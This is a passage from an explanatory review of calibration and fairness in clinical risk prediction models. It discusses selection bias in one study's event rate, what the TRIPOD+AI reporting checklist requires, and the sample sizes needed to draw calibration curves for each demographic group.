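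Harris and colleagues excluded people who left the health system without a recorded event, because their outcomes were unknown, but kept those who had an event before leaving. The event rate of 29.6% in their data is therefore probably too high, and the model would overestimate risk for new patients in every group. Barda and colleagues provide better evidence that subgroup calibration is achievable, because they tested their repaired cardiovascular and fracture scores on patients they had set aside.

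### What reporting guidance asks for

Harris and colleagues followed TRIPOD, a checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Its 2024 update, *TRIPOD+AI* by Collins, Moons and colleagues, has 27 items and covers both regression and machine learning. Researchers following it should name their performance measures (e.g. discrimination, calibration and clinical utility), report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups, such as sociodemographic ones, and describe anything they did to make the model fair.

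The checklist covers what a paper should contain and sets no standard for model performance, so it does not limit the calibration error in any group. A researcher could arguably satisfy the subgroup item without measuring calibration in any group. Bradley and colleagues, for example, reported AUCs, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values by race for every pneumonia score, but no measure of calibration.

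A calibration curve for each group would be more informative but needs more data. In the Louisville study, 486 White patients and 100 Black patients died. As a rule of thumb, a reliable curve needs 200 cases and 200 non-cases, so only the White patients had enough deaths. For points-based scores, researchers can at least publish the number of patients and deaths at each score in each group, as Miller and colleagues nearly do with their tiers. Other researchers could then pool the figures from several hospitals until even the smaller groups have enough deaths.
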